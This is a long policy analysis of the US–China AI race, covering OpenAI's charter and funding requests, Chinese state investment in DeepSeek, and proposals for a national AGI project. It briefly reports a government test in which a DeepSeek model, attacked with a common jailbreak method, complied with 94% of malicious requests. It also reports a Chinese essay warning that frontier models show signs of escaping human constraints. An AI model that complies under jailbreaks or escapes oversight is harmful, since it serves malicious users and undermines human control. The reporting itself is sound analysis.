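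The account depends on what people remember of private meetings nine years earlier, so the exact words are uncertain. Altman certainly liked the comparison. In May 2015 he had emailed Elon Musk, later a co-founder of OpenAI, to say that the world needed a Manhattan Project for AI, Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Altman could also point to a real Chinese policy, though it was a broad industrial plan, which is very different from a crash programme to build AGI. Beijing announced in July 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Chinese state funds have since invested in AI developers.

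A developer that wants public money to match a foreign programme has an interest in making that programme sound large. Intelligence officials could check what Altman told them, but most legislators and voters could not have. If Washington had believed him and paid for a large American project, Beijing might have responded by starting the programme he had described. In 2019, OpenAI got its first billion dollars from Microsoft instead.

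### Inviting countries to bid

OpenAI's leaders also discussed raising money from several governments at once. Page Hedley, then a policy and ethics adviser at the company, had presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race, including an international body through which countries would cooperate on safety. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now OpenAI's president, instead proposed that OpenAI could get rival governments, including those of China and Russia, to outbid each other for its technology. Hedley said Brockman's reasoning seemed to be that this had worked for nuclear weapons, Landymore reports in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*.

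Staff called the idea the "countries plan". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, said it aimed to create a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would have to fund OpenAI, because not funding it would be "kind of dangerous". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by choosing one option whatever the other side does, but if both choose it, both end up worse off than if neither had.

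To illustrate the offer with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI offers its technology to two rival states at a price of 1. If only one state has the technology, it gains an advantage worth 3 and its rival loses 3, but if both have it, neither gains an advantage.

| | State B refuses | State B pays |
|---|---|---|
| **State A refuses** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: 2 |
| **State A pays** | A: 2, B: −3 | A: −1, B: −1 |

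If B refuses, A gets 2 by paying and 0 by refusing. If B pays, A gets −1 by paying and −3 by refusing. Paying is better for A by 2 in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore pay, and each ends up 1 worse off than if both had refused. Before the offer, a state could ignore OpenAI without losing anything, but afterwards it has to worry about what its rival will do.

A bidding war for exclusive access would be even worse for the states. The winner gains 3 and the loser loses 3, so each state would pay up to 6 to be the winner. If they bid the price up that far, the winner is left with 3 − 6 = −3, the same as the loser. OpenAI collects 6, compared with 2 from selling to both at the fixed price.

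The states could have escaped by agreeing that neither would buy, and a body like the one Hedley suggested might have helped them trust the agreement. They could also have funded laboratories of their own. In 2017 OpenAI had no technology that a great power needed, so the threat would have depended on convincing governments that it soon would. Even if OpenAI had never sold anything, the plan could have increased the danger by persuading several governments that they were in a race.

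The proposal upset some staff, including a junior researcher who remembered thinking it was "insane". Executives discussed the proposal with at least one potential donor, then abandoned it later that month after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley believed Altman always cared more about the risk of losing staff than the risk of a war between great powers.

OpenAI disputes this history, calling the New Yorker's characterisation "ridiculous" and saying that people had at most "batted around" ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. Brockman also said he had not been serious. Marantz recalled another defence, that the executives had been talking about giving the technology to other countries, not selling it.

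Clark now works for Anthropic, a competitor, so his account calls for some caution. But Farrow and Marantz also reviewed documents from the time, and companies do not usually take an idle suggestion to a donor. The story had already surfaced in 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had heard from multiple people about a plan to start a bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. He said he had not seen the memo, so his account is evidence that the story was circulating among people who knew the company, but not independent proof of it. The plan was probably more serious than OpenAI admits, although it never came to fruition.

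The threat to resign worked because OpenAI needed its researchers and could not easily replace them. Aschenbrenner expects researchers' influence to shrink as AI takes over more of the laboratories' work. A similar plan might meet less resistance at a company whose models do much of the research.

### The promise to assist another project

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, took a very different approach to competition. OpenAI wrote that it feared the last stage of AGI development could turn into "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

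In the 2013 race model, a promise like this reduces the danger as long as no third team is close. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) lists the clause, along with the cap on shareholders' returns, among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

OpenAI did not mention states in the charter or limit its promise to private developers. A government-owned or government-funded laboratory could have qualified if it was careful and close enough to success. OpenAI would have had good reasons to help one, since a government can protect a project from theft better than most companies can and does not need to release products to pay for it.

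The harder condition is "value-aligned", which OpenAI left undefined. Elsewhere in the charter, it promised to avoid enabling uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power" and said its primary duty was to humanity. A government project run for military advantage would be hard to reconcile with either commitment. An international project would fit better, as would a national one with a binding agreement to share the benefits. The project's nationality would also have mattered in practice, because US export rules would probably have stopped OpenAI from assisting a Chinese state laboratory, however careful the laboratory was.

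In 2017, Altman responded to a supposed Chinese state project by asking for money to compete with it. This is consistent with the charter if he thought the project was reckless, but he had no evidence about its safety practices, or even that it existed. OpenAI would probably lack such evidence about any real state programme too, because of secrecy, and would struggle to estimate its prospects over the next two years.

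### Who would decide, and who could enforce it

OpenAI did not specify in the charter who would decide whether to step aside, so the decision would have fallen to its leadership. They would have had to accept that a competitor was careful and ahead, and then give up what might be the most valuable technology in history. The two-year trigger was only an example of what a "typical" condition "might be".

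Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", meaning the rapid rise towards superintelligence. Farrow and Marantz suggest that, under the charter, this was arguably the moment when OpenAI might stop competing with other companies. But the condition requires another project to get there first, so fast progress alone does not meet it. A company that believes it is in the lead, or roughly level, can always say that the condition has not been met. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for that other project among private developers, given its safety mission and the strength of its models, and OpenAI has continued to compete with it.

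While OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft in 2019, Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to preserve this clause, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed", he told the New Yorker. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he does not remember this.

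A veto over mergers would not have stopped OpenAI from sharing research or lending staff to another project. But it let Microsoft block a merger, the most complete form of assistance, and Microsoft would have had little reason to let a competitor absorb a company it had invested in. Amodei runs a rival company, so his memory of the argument may not be neutral, but it is easier to check whether the contract contains a veto than who said what in a meeting.

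The project hoping for help would have had little basis for a lawsuit, because OpenAI had made its promise to the public and had no contract with that project. State attorneys general were in a stronger position, since they supervise charities. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object on several conditions, including that the new company use the charter's principles in carrying out its mission (Delaware News, 2025).

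The critics at Not For Private Gain had listed the promise's fate as "unknown" under an earlier version of the restructuring, but in an update that November they recorded it as kept, along with the rest of the charter. The promise therefore had more legal support after the restructuring than when OpenAI first published it. But an attorney general trying to enforce it would have to show that a particular project was value-aligned and likely to succeed within two years. Experts would disagree about both, and the race could be over before a court decided.

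OpenAI's spending has also made the promise harder to keep. In 2018, stepping aside would have disappointed some donors and staff. Warren (2026), a US senator's January letter to Altman, put the company's commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, against annualised revenue of $20 billion in 2025. If OpenAI stopped competing now, it would struggle to pay for the data centres it has ordered, and its suppliers and their lenders would suffer too.

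### The principles of April 2026

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published a new set of five principles under Altman's name: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) contains no promise to stop competing with anyone. In the closest passage, Altman said he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to sufficiently solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems before going further with its own work.

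This is in some ways broader than the old promise, because it mentions governments explicitly and could apply when OpenAI is in the lead. OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on shared capability thresholds is a plausible example of such collaboration. But Altman described an expectation. He named no trigger and did not commit OpenAI to giving anything up, and OpenAI could collaborate for a while and then resume the race. Cooperation with a government can also have little to do with solving safety problems. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reached an agreement with the Pentagon that Altman later said the company "shouldn't have rushed" to announce, according to Fortune (2026).

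Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside, and connected the new principles with a post on Altman's personal blog that compared AGI to a "ring of power" that drives people to behave wildly. Altman argued that the only remedy is to spread the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. This is hard to reconcile with the charter's promise. Assisting one careful project would reduce the pressure to cut corners, but it would also leave that project in control of AGI. If a state owned the project, its government would hold the power that OpenAI's founders had wanted to keep out of any single person's hands. Spreading the technology widely avoids this, but it leaves more developers competing.

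The charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, however, with the promise intact, and Delaware's condition refers to the charter. Altman promised in the new principles to be transparent about when, how and why they change, but he did not explain there why they omit the promise to assist. Until OpenAI clarifies this, another developer would be unwise to rely on its help, though a state official might still try to hold the company to the promise.

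### Loan guarantees and a federal "backstop"

In March 2025 OpenAI recommended that the US government offer tax credits, loans and other support to companies building AI infrastructure. On October 27, Christopher Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, sent a longer list of requests to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

OpenAI again gave China as the main reason for urgency, but this time it supplied figures that officials could check. Lehane (2025) wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. He called the difference an "electron gap" and proposed a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. The comparison is a much better argument than the 2017 claim, but it is weak evidence of who is ahead in AI, because most of the new electricity goes to other uses and power helps a country train models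 only if it also has the chips.

Lehane asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, including makers of transformers and other electricity grid parts. With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower cannot. Lenders then charge less interest because taxpayers have taken on much of the risk. On a $10 billion loan, a rate one percentage point lower saves the borrower $100 million a year. He also wanted Congress to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres.

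On November 5 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, went further, saying in a public interview that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow companies to finance chips for data centres. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied, "Exactly". After heavy criticism she withdrew the remark, saying that the word "backstop" had muddied her point and that OpenAI was not seeking one for its infrastructure commitments.

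In a November 6 post, Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", and said taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions, as Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reported. He acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for building semiconductor factories in the United States, according to techpartner.news' *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout*. In a statement quoted by PYMNTS, the company later called such support for manufacturers "super different" from guarantees to OpenAI.

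The table sets out who would have received the money under each proposal.

| Proposal in 2025 | Who would receive the support | What OpenAI would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantees for buying US-made chips (September white paper) | AI companies that buy the chips | Cheaper borrowing, if it qualified |
| Grants, loans and loan guarantees (October letter) | Makers of grid parts, raw materials and chip inputs | Faster and possibly cheaper construction |
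| A wider 35% tax credit (October letter) | Companies that invest in chip supplies, grid parts, servers and data centres | Lower costs for itself or its partners |
| A federal backstop for chip financing (Friar's interview) | Lenders that finance chips for data centres | Cheaper borrowing for itself or its partners |

Altman's denial is accurate about the loan guarantees in the October letter, since Lehane had requested those for manufacturers. It is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's September white paper, which recommended guarantees to help AI companies buy American chips, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by PYMNTS. Warren pointed out that Altman had turned down guarantees for OpenAI without rejecting them for the industry, and that OpenAI would benefit substantially from industry-wide support because it planned to spend so much. In the post containing his denial, Altman also encouraged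 governments to build their own AI infrastructure, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. OpenAI has since offered the US government shares in the company.

A government guarantee on the loans for OpenAI's data centres would also have affected the company's promise to step aside. The government would have lost money if OpenAI stopped competing, so officials would have had a financial reason to keep it in the race, even if a more careful developer was ahead.

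The White House responded to Friar's remarks before Altman posted. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI". He said the country had at least five major frontier model companies, and that if one failed, others would take its place. The government wanted to make permitting and power generation easier instead, according to Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025). This would help every American developer that builds data centres, without making the government depend on one company's success.

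Sacks ruled out rescuing a failed company, but he did not reject the tax credit or the support for manufacturers. Warren wrote to him on November 18 asking for a firmer commitment, and he had not replied by late January. He can easily stand by his statement while AI companies can still borrow, but it would be much harder if a developer's failure threatened its lenders or if the Pentagon depended on its models.

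## Chinese state investment in DeepSeek and other laboratories

Altman could not support his 2017 claim about a Chinese AGI project, but in 2026 the Chinese company register listed state investors as shareholders in AI developers. The best-known case is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that showed in 2025 that a Chinese developer could compete with the best American ones using less compute. It accepted its first outside investment in 2026, and the terms indicate much about how much control the Chinese state has bought.

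### DeepSeek's first outside money

Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund billionaire, founded DeepSeek in 2023 and for years refused outside investment. In early 2025 he owned 84% of the company, and people connected with his fund, High-Flyer, held the rest, according to Dataconomy's *Why DeepSeek CEO is turning down millions in funding* (2025). He disliked investors' focus on quick returns and did not want to share control. Nover wrote at the time, in *DeepSeek says no to outside investment*, that Liang was also reluctant to take money that might stop DeepSeek giving its models away.

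By April 2026 Liang was looking for investors to pay for research and compute. He was himself the largest backer, contributing about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised, as Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. In May Fortune had incorrectly named the lead investor as the Big Fund, a state fund that finances Chinese chipmakers.

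All but one of the other investors put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, an unusual arrangement that gives them a share of the profits but no votes in DeepSeek and bars them from selling for five years. The exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, which invested 1 billion yuan directly in DeepSeek, kept its voting rights and avoided the lock-up, according to TrendForce (2026), which was relaying a report in The Information.

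Reuters could not immediately verify that report, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. Part of it was confirmed in July, when the company register showed the fund as a direct shareholder with 0.28%, according to *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* in the financial newspaper 证券时报. The claim that the fund has voting rights still relies on The Information's sources, though direct shareholders normally have them.

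DeepSeek began raising more money within weeks. Liang suspended the talks in July, partly out of frustration that remarks attributed to him had spread online, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The talks later resumed, and the round was about twice the size of the first. State investors supplied 27% of it, compared with 2% in June, according to *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting.

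| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 51 billion yuan (over $7 billion) | About 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| Valuation afterwards | 320 to 400 billion yuan, depending on the estimate | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| Largest backers | Liang (about 20 billion yuan) and the internet company Tencent (about 10 billion) | Tencent and the battery maker CATL (10 billion each) |
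| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |

### What the state's shares are worth

The state investors in the second round included the telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life, and the financial firms CITIC Securities and CICC. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that they invested through another partnership that Liang controls and that, like everyone else in it, they have no votes in DeepSeek. State investors therefore supplied roughly 28 billion yuan in October, nearly all of it without voting rights.

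The National AI Industry Investment Fund seems to have bought shares directly again. It reportedly invested another 1 billion yuan, but it is not among the partnership's 31 outside investors. DeepSeek's registered capital also rose by slightly more than the partnership's stake accounts for, and the difference is worth almost exactly 1 billion yuan at the new valuation. If the fund made that purchase, it now owns about 0.4% of the company.

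With a 0.4% stake, the fund cannot outvote Liang, who still holds an estimated 67.42% directly and indirectly, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). Its votes may still be useful, since it can attend shareholders' meetings, ask questions there and hear about major decisions early. The fund also got terms that Tencent did not, which suggests that Liang either could not refuse the state or did not want to.

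However, Liang refused other state investors. 杨 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* that at least one stayed out of the second round because its own rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure. Other investors who asked for better terms were told that the terms were not negotiable. DeepSeek had more offers than it could accept, so it could lose a few. The state's investment makes DeepSeek a state-backed programme, but most of its money has come from private companies, investment funds and Liang.

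This could change if DeepSeek sells shares to the public. It has hired CITIC Securities, one of its new investors, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. A Chinese listing needs the securities regulator's approval, so the state would have a say over DeepSeek's future fundraising whatever happened to the state's own shares.

### Moonshot AI and the count of state-linked deals

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi chatbot, also has a mix of state and private investors. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Moonshot's new shareholders include a Beijing city fund for AI, a fund under the state-owned Shanghai Guosheng Group, and China Mobile. The venture arm of Meituan, a private food delivery company, led the funding round, and Alibaba and Tencent were already shareholders. Moonshot raised more than $3.9 billion in the first five months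 of 2026.

Cheng's article in China Daily, a state newspaper, presents the buyers as a "national team" backing a few champions, which may exaggerate how closely the investors coordinate. A city fund may mainly want local jobs and tax revenue, while China Mobile wants AI products to sell to its subscribers.

Government-linked investors in China took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to figures from the research firm PitchBook that Fortune reported. The count includes chipmakers and other AI companies as well as developers of large models. It also counts a 0.3% stake the same as a majority purchase, so it is better evidence of the state's interest in AI than of its control over AI companies.

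Private money has also become scarcer. Chinese AI companies raised about $23 billion in 2021 but only $10 billion to $11 billion a year from 2024. DeepSeek's second round alone exceeded that annual total. Since January 2025 the US government has banned American investors from backing Chinese AI and chip companies. In April 2026 China's economic planning agency reportedly told the AI developers Moonshot and StepFun, and TikTok's owner ByteDance, not to accept American capital without its approval. By restricting American investment, both governments have made state investors more important to Chinese developers, even where those investors have no votes.

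### How Beijing directs companies it does not own

The Chinese state exerts only a small part of its influence through shareholdings. The Cairo Review calls the controls around private developers a "strategic exoskeleton". Officials can use model registration to demand changes before a release, and can also demand them through cybersecurity reviews and data rules.

China's plan for 2026 to 2030 provides for governments to buy and lease compute, monitor the national supply and evaluate models. Officials who allocate subsidised compute can reward developers that work on the state's priorities. Developers have a strong reason to cooperate, because the best chips are expensive and hard to get.

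The state also invests through companies it owns. The agency that supervises them has told the largest to invest more in compute and support open-source AI. China Mobile is a shareholder in both DeepSeek and Moonshot, runs large cloud computing facilities, and could offer Moonshot's Kimi to hundreds of millions of subscribers. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences quoted by Cheng, says state investors increasingly offer compute, data and industrial contacts as well as capital. He cites DeepSeek's reported move to Huawei's Ascend chips as an example of how such capital could reduce dependence on foreign technology.

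With these means available, Beijing would gain little by seizing a laboratory and could lose researchers and slow development. Liang has built DeepSeek around research with no immediate commercial use, which an official might find hard to justify in an annual budget.

The Cairo Review lists conditions that might change Beijing's mind: an indispensable laboratory that resists guidance, a serious safety or political incident, a crisis over Taiwan, or laboratories' use of foreign data centres beyond official control. It describes an American breakthrough as perhaps the most important condition, if it came while China depended on private companies whose interests differed from the state's. Even then, it expects tighter licensing and compulsory government access before any takeover. This is one analyst's reading of Chinese policy, but it fits the DeepSeek deals, in which the state invested a large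 sum and left the founder in charge.

### How far behind China is in compute

State support matters less if developers cannot buy enough chips. US export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy legally, and the shortage has raised prices. During the four months when DeepSeek was raising its second round, the Chinese price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan. This was more than five times the price in most other countries, according to 智东西, and rising chip costs were one reason DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target.

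At that price, DeepSeek could buy about 5,500 servers, or 44,000 chips, if it spent all 105.5 billion yuan on them. A developer elsewhere could buy the same hardware for about $3 billion. This comparison is only a rough guide, because DeepSeek can reduce the cost by using Huawei's chips and must also pay for staff, buildings and power. But it shows why the largest venture financing ever raised by a Chinese AI company still leaves DeepSeek behind American competitors.

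Domestic chips have not closed China's compute gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work. This qualifies Lehane's "electron gap", since extra electricity is of limited use to a country short of chips.

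Epoch AI's estimate compares single sites, but a country can spread its chips over many smaller ones. A fourteenfold gap in compute also does not mean a fourteenfold gap in ability. DeepSeek became famous for getting more out of its hardware than others had thought possible, and developers behind the leaders can learn from published work and from the leaders' own models. Liang himself reportedly told investors that China still lagged behind the United States and relied on Nvidia, though Fan and Li had not verified the remarks.

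Chinese developers do much better in some markets. OpenRouter is a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. In one week in the summer of 2026, the Chinese models in its rankings processed more than five times as much text as the American ones. The figure overstates China's position in the whole market because the rankings exclude most people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. But it suggests that cheap open-weight models can be very popular without being the most capable.

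### Whether China is racing to AGI

Official Chinese policy mostly concerns the use of AI. Under the slogan "AI Plus", Beijing wants to spread it through factories, public services and scientific research. The state's investments fit this aim. Kaidi Gao, a PitchBook analyst, told Fortune that the state knows it cannot match Nvidia and the other AI giants, so it puts money where it can more readily help, such as chips and computing infrastructure. Beijing has also let many developers compete for scarce chips, whereas a government that expected AGI to be decisive within a few years would have reason to concentrate them in one or two laboratories.

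ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which includes a translated interview with Liang from July 2024, describes DeepSeek as a laboratory devoted to AGI and fundamental research. According to a source who spoke to Jiang, Liang told prospective investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. His managers said that research would come before revenue.

Minutes of an investors' meeting that leaked that summer, if genuine, support this account. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* interprets them as expressing a belief that automated learning leads inevitably to general intelligence, and that this is the only problem worth solving at present. Liang's claims are more credible than the ambitions most founders describe to investors, because he has held to them for at least two years, put in 20 billion yuan of his own money and made his investors give up their votes.

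At least one leading Chinese developer is trying to build AGI, and state investors are helping to pay for it. This does not necessarily mean that the Chinese state is racing to AGI. Its investors may want a share of the profits or a strong domestic supplier, and they have not acquired the power to set DeepSeek's goals. A secret government project is possible, but it would have to compete for chips that already sell to Chinese companies for several times the normal price.

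This gives a careful American developer less reason to hurry than talk of a Chinese "Manhattan Project" does. It is only partly reassuring, because data centres built for factories and public services can also train frontier models, and Beijing could change its priorities before outsiders noticed.

### What Chinese laboratories and officials say and do about safety

Chinese developers have made safety promises similar to those of Western ones. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments that included red-teaming (attacking their own models to find weaknesses). However, in September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's most secure model using a common method of getting round safeguards, and the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. The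 centre belongs to a rival government, but the difference is too large to be explained by bias alone. DeepSeek has since released newer models.

DeepSeek's plan to keep publishing its weights is probably more important. Liang has promised investors that the company will do so while pursuing AGI. Open weights let outsiders study a model and prevent any one company or government from controlling it, but anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards. The risks grow with the model's abilities, and Liang's promise, as reported, does not depend on how capable the models become.

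Chinese officials regulate AI more than American ones do, though much of their concern is political. The Cairo Review lists sensitive information getting past regulators among the incidents that could provoke tougher controls. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for managing AI's risks throughout a system's life. Under official policy, military AI should be "safe, reliable, controllable" and the state has final authority, so a private laboratory would have no veto.

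In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

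Party officials learn from *Qiushi* which ideas they may take seriously, so its essay makes it harder to argue that nobody in Beijing would listen to a case for restraint. However, the essay does not bind any developer, and China may use concern about safety partly to gain influence over international rules. The essay could also weaken the case for restraint, because an official who believes in an intelligence explosion may conclude that China has to reach it before the United States does.

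### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei has made the best-known argument that safety requires staying ahead of China. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about AI's benefits, he wrote that nothing guarantees the technology will favour democracy. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and deny its adversaries the means to do the same. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. He hoped that even its rivals would eventually prefer accepting the offer to competing.

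*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) is about the dangers of AI, including that it could make biological weapons easier to design. Amodei argues that democracies cannot just stop building AI, because authoritarian states would carry on. But if export controls held those states back for a few years, democracies could spend some of that time building AI more carefully and still finish first. Laws and industry standards would keep their own companies from racing each other. He also wants limits on how democracies use AI, since a government could turn it on its own citizens.

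In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, Amodei wants a longer lead so that the leader can take more safety precautions. The prices that DeepSeek faces suggest that export controls lengthen that lead. Using the lead for safety is harder. A country can be years ahead while its best companies are only weeks apart, and then none of them can slow down without losing to a domestic rival. Anthropic's promise to delay applies if no competitor is close, so a domestic rival could keep it from taking effect however far behind China was. Amodei's plan therefore depends as much on domestic regulation as on chip controls.

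His critics focus on how the plan looks from Beijing. The Cairo Review objects that he merges the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety measures with the claim that the United States and its laboratories should keep a decisive advantage over China. Chinese officials then have trouble telling an American safety rule from an attempt at containment.

American officials can likewise see a Chinese proposal for joint safety work as a way to obtain American technology or gain time to catch up. Chinese analysts cite the Anthropic engineers working at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, as evidence that American laboratories serve the state. American analysts often treat Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalised, although The Cairo Review finds no evidence that they are deeply involved in military work. Such involvement would be hard for outsiders to detect,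 and the Chinese military can use open-weight models without their developers' help.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects the comparison between AI chips and nuclear weapons because people use the same chips for video games and medical imaging. He has an obvious interest in selling to China, but he is right that a rule suited to bombs would affect much harmless work. Lehane of OpenAI has suggested that the United States use its lead to create a global AI safety body. It might include China and work somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

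The critics are persuasive about how suspicion spreads, but they overstate how much of it American developers cause. In 2017, four years before Anthropic was founded, Beijing set a goal of leading the world in AI, and it would probably want its own chips and models whatever Amodei wrote. Whether chip controls make the race safer depends on how far they extend the American lead and how much enmity they add. Both sides are partly guessing, because prices and data centres give some idea of the lead but not of the enmity.

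Some measures would help under either view. Better protection for model weights preserves the American lead without depriving China of anything it is entitled to. A channel for reporting serious AI incidents would not give either country the other's technology. The Cairo Review recommends a narrow agenda of this kind, including advance notice of models with dangerous hacking or biological abilities. If Beijing saw a merged American project as a weapons programme, the two countries would find it harder to agree on such an agenda.

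## Proposals for a single American project

Some American officials and researchers want the US government to merge the country's frontier AI work into one project. Safety-focused developers would then work inside a state-backed programme instead of competing with one. Advocates usually compare the idea with the Manhattan Project, the US government programme that built the first atomic bombs. Merging AI work in this way is called centralisation, a term that also covers a merger across several allied countries.

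### What the advocates want

The idea reached Congress in November 2024 as the first recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China. The report, approved by all 12 commissioners, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud computing and data centre companies. The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the US system for defence orders, so that suppliers had to fill the project's orders first.

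Under this plan the existing companies would become contractors and keep their owners. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, told Axios (2025) that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. When the interviewer asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, an argument about who should control AGI that assumes someone can.

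The commission's introduction lists AI, batteries, robotics and aviation among the industries that Beijing wants to dominate, but does not describe a Chinese crash programme to build AGI. Kuiken argued that the United States should expect to be surprised by China's progress and should not wait for intelligence agencies to report it. By that reasoning, the country should race regardless of the evidence about China.

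Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan, from the same year, would change the companies much more. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). They might form a joint venture with the government and the cloud companies, with a relationship to the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The companies could sell civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed, but military uses would stay with the government.

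Aschenbrenner argues for a single American project because he thinks start-ups cannot keep Chinese spies out, and that no chief executive or nonprofit board should command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He also expects competing companies to rush through the stage at which AI begins to improve itself, when a pause might be most useful. He presents the project mainly as a prediction, though he spends much of the chapter arguing that it is the only sane option.

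Aschenbrenner expected laboratories to merge and Congress to provide trillions of dollars. Neither had happened by late May 2026, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, however, and some people in the industry expect the government to intervene. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, said in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the laboratories, Fortune reported.

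A looser version is modelled on Operation Warp Speed, a programme begun in 2020 in which the US government paid several drug companies to develop Covid-19 vaccines and ordered doses before it knew which vaccines would work. For AI, the government could place large advance orders with several developers, which would stay independent and keep competing. But the vaccine programme had clinical trials to show whether a product was safe. Nobody has an equally reliable test for AGI, so a government that paid for speed could make the race worse.

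The US government might be able to create a single project without buying or seizing a company. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the supply of essential materials. If the project took most of the available compute, nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that using the act this way would be contentious, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

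### How large a training run the country could afford

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what a national project could do if it pooled private compute and spent as large a share of the economy as earlier national programmes. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year now. The Apollo programme peaked at 0.8%, or about $244 billion. The table below shows the paper's calculation for the larger sum, with compute measured in arithmetic operations.

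| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Spending each year for three years | $244 billion |
| Share of spending that goes on hardware | 80% |
| Speed that a dollar of hardware buys in the first year | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second |
| Yearly improvement in speed per dollar | 30% |
| Combined speed of all the hardware after three years | About 1.7 × 10²² operations a second |
| Length of the training run | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds |
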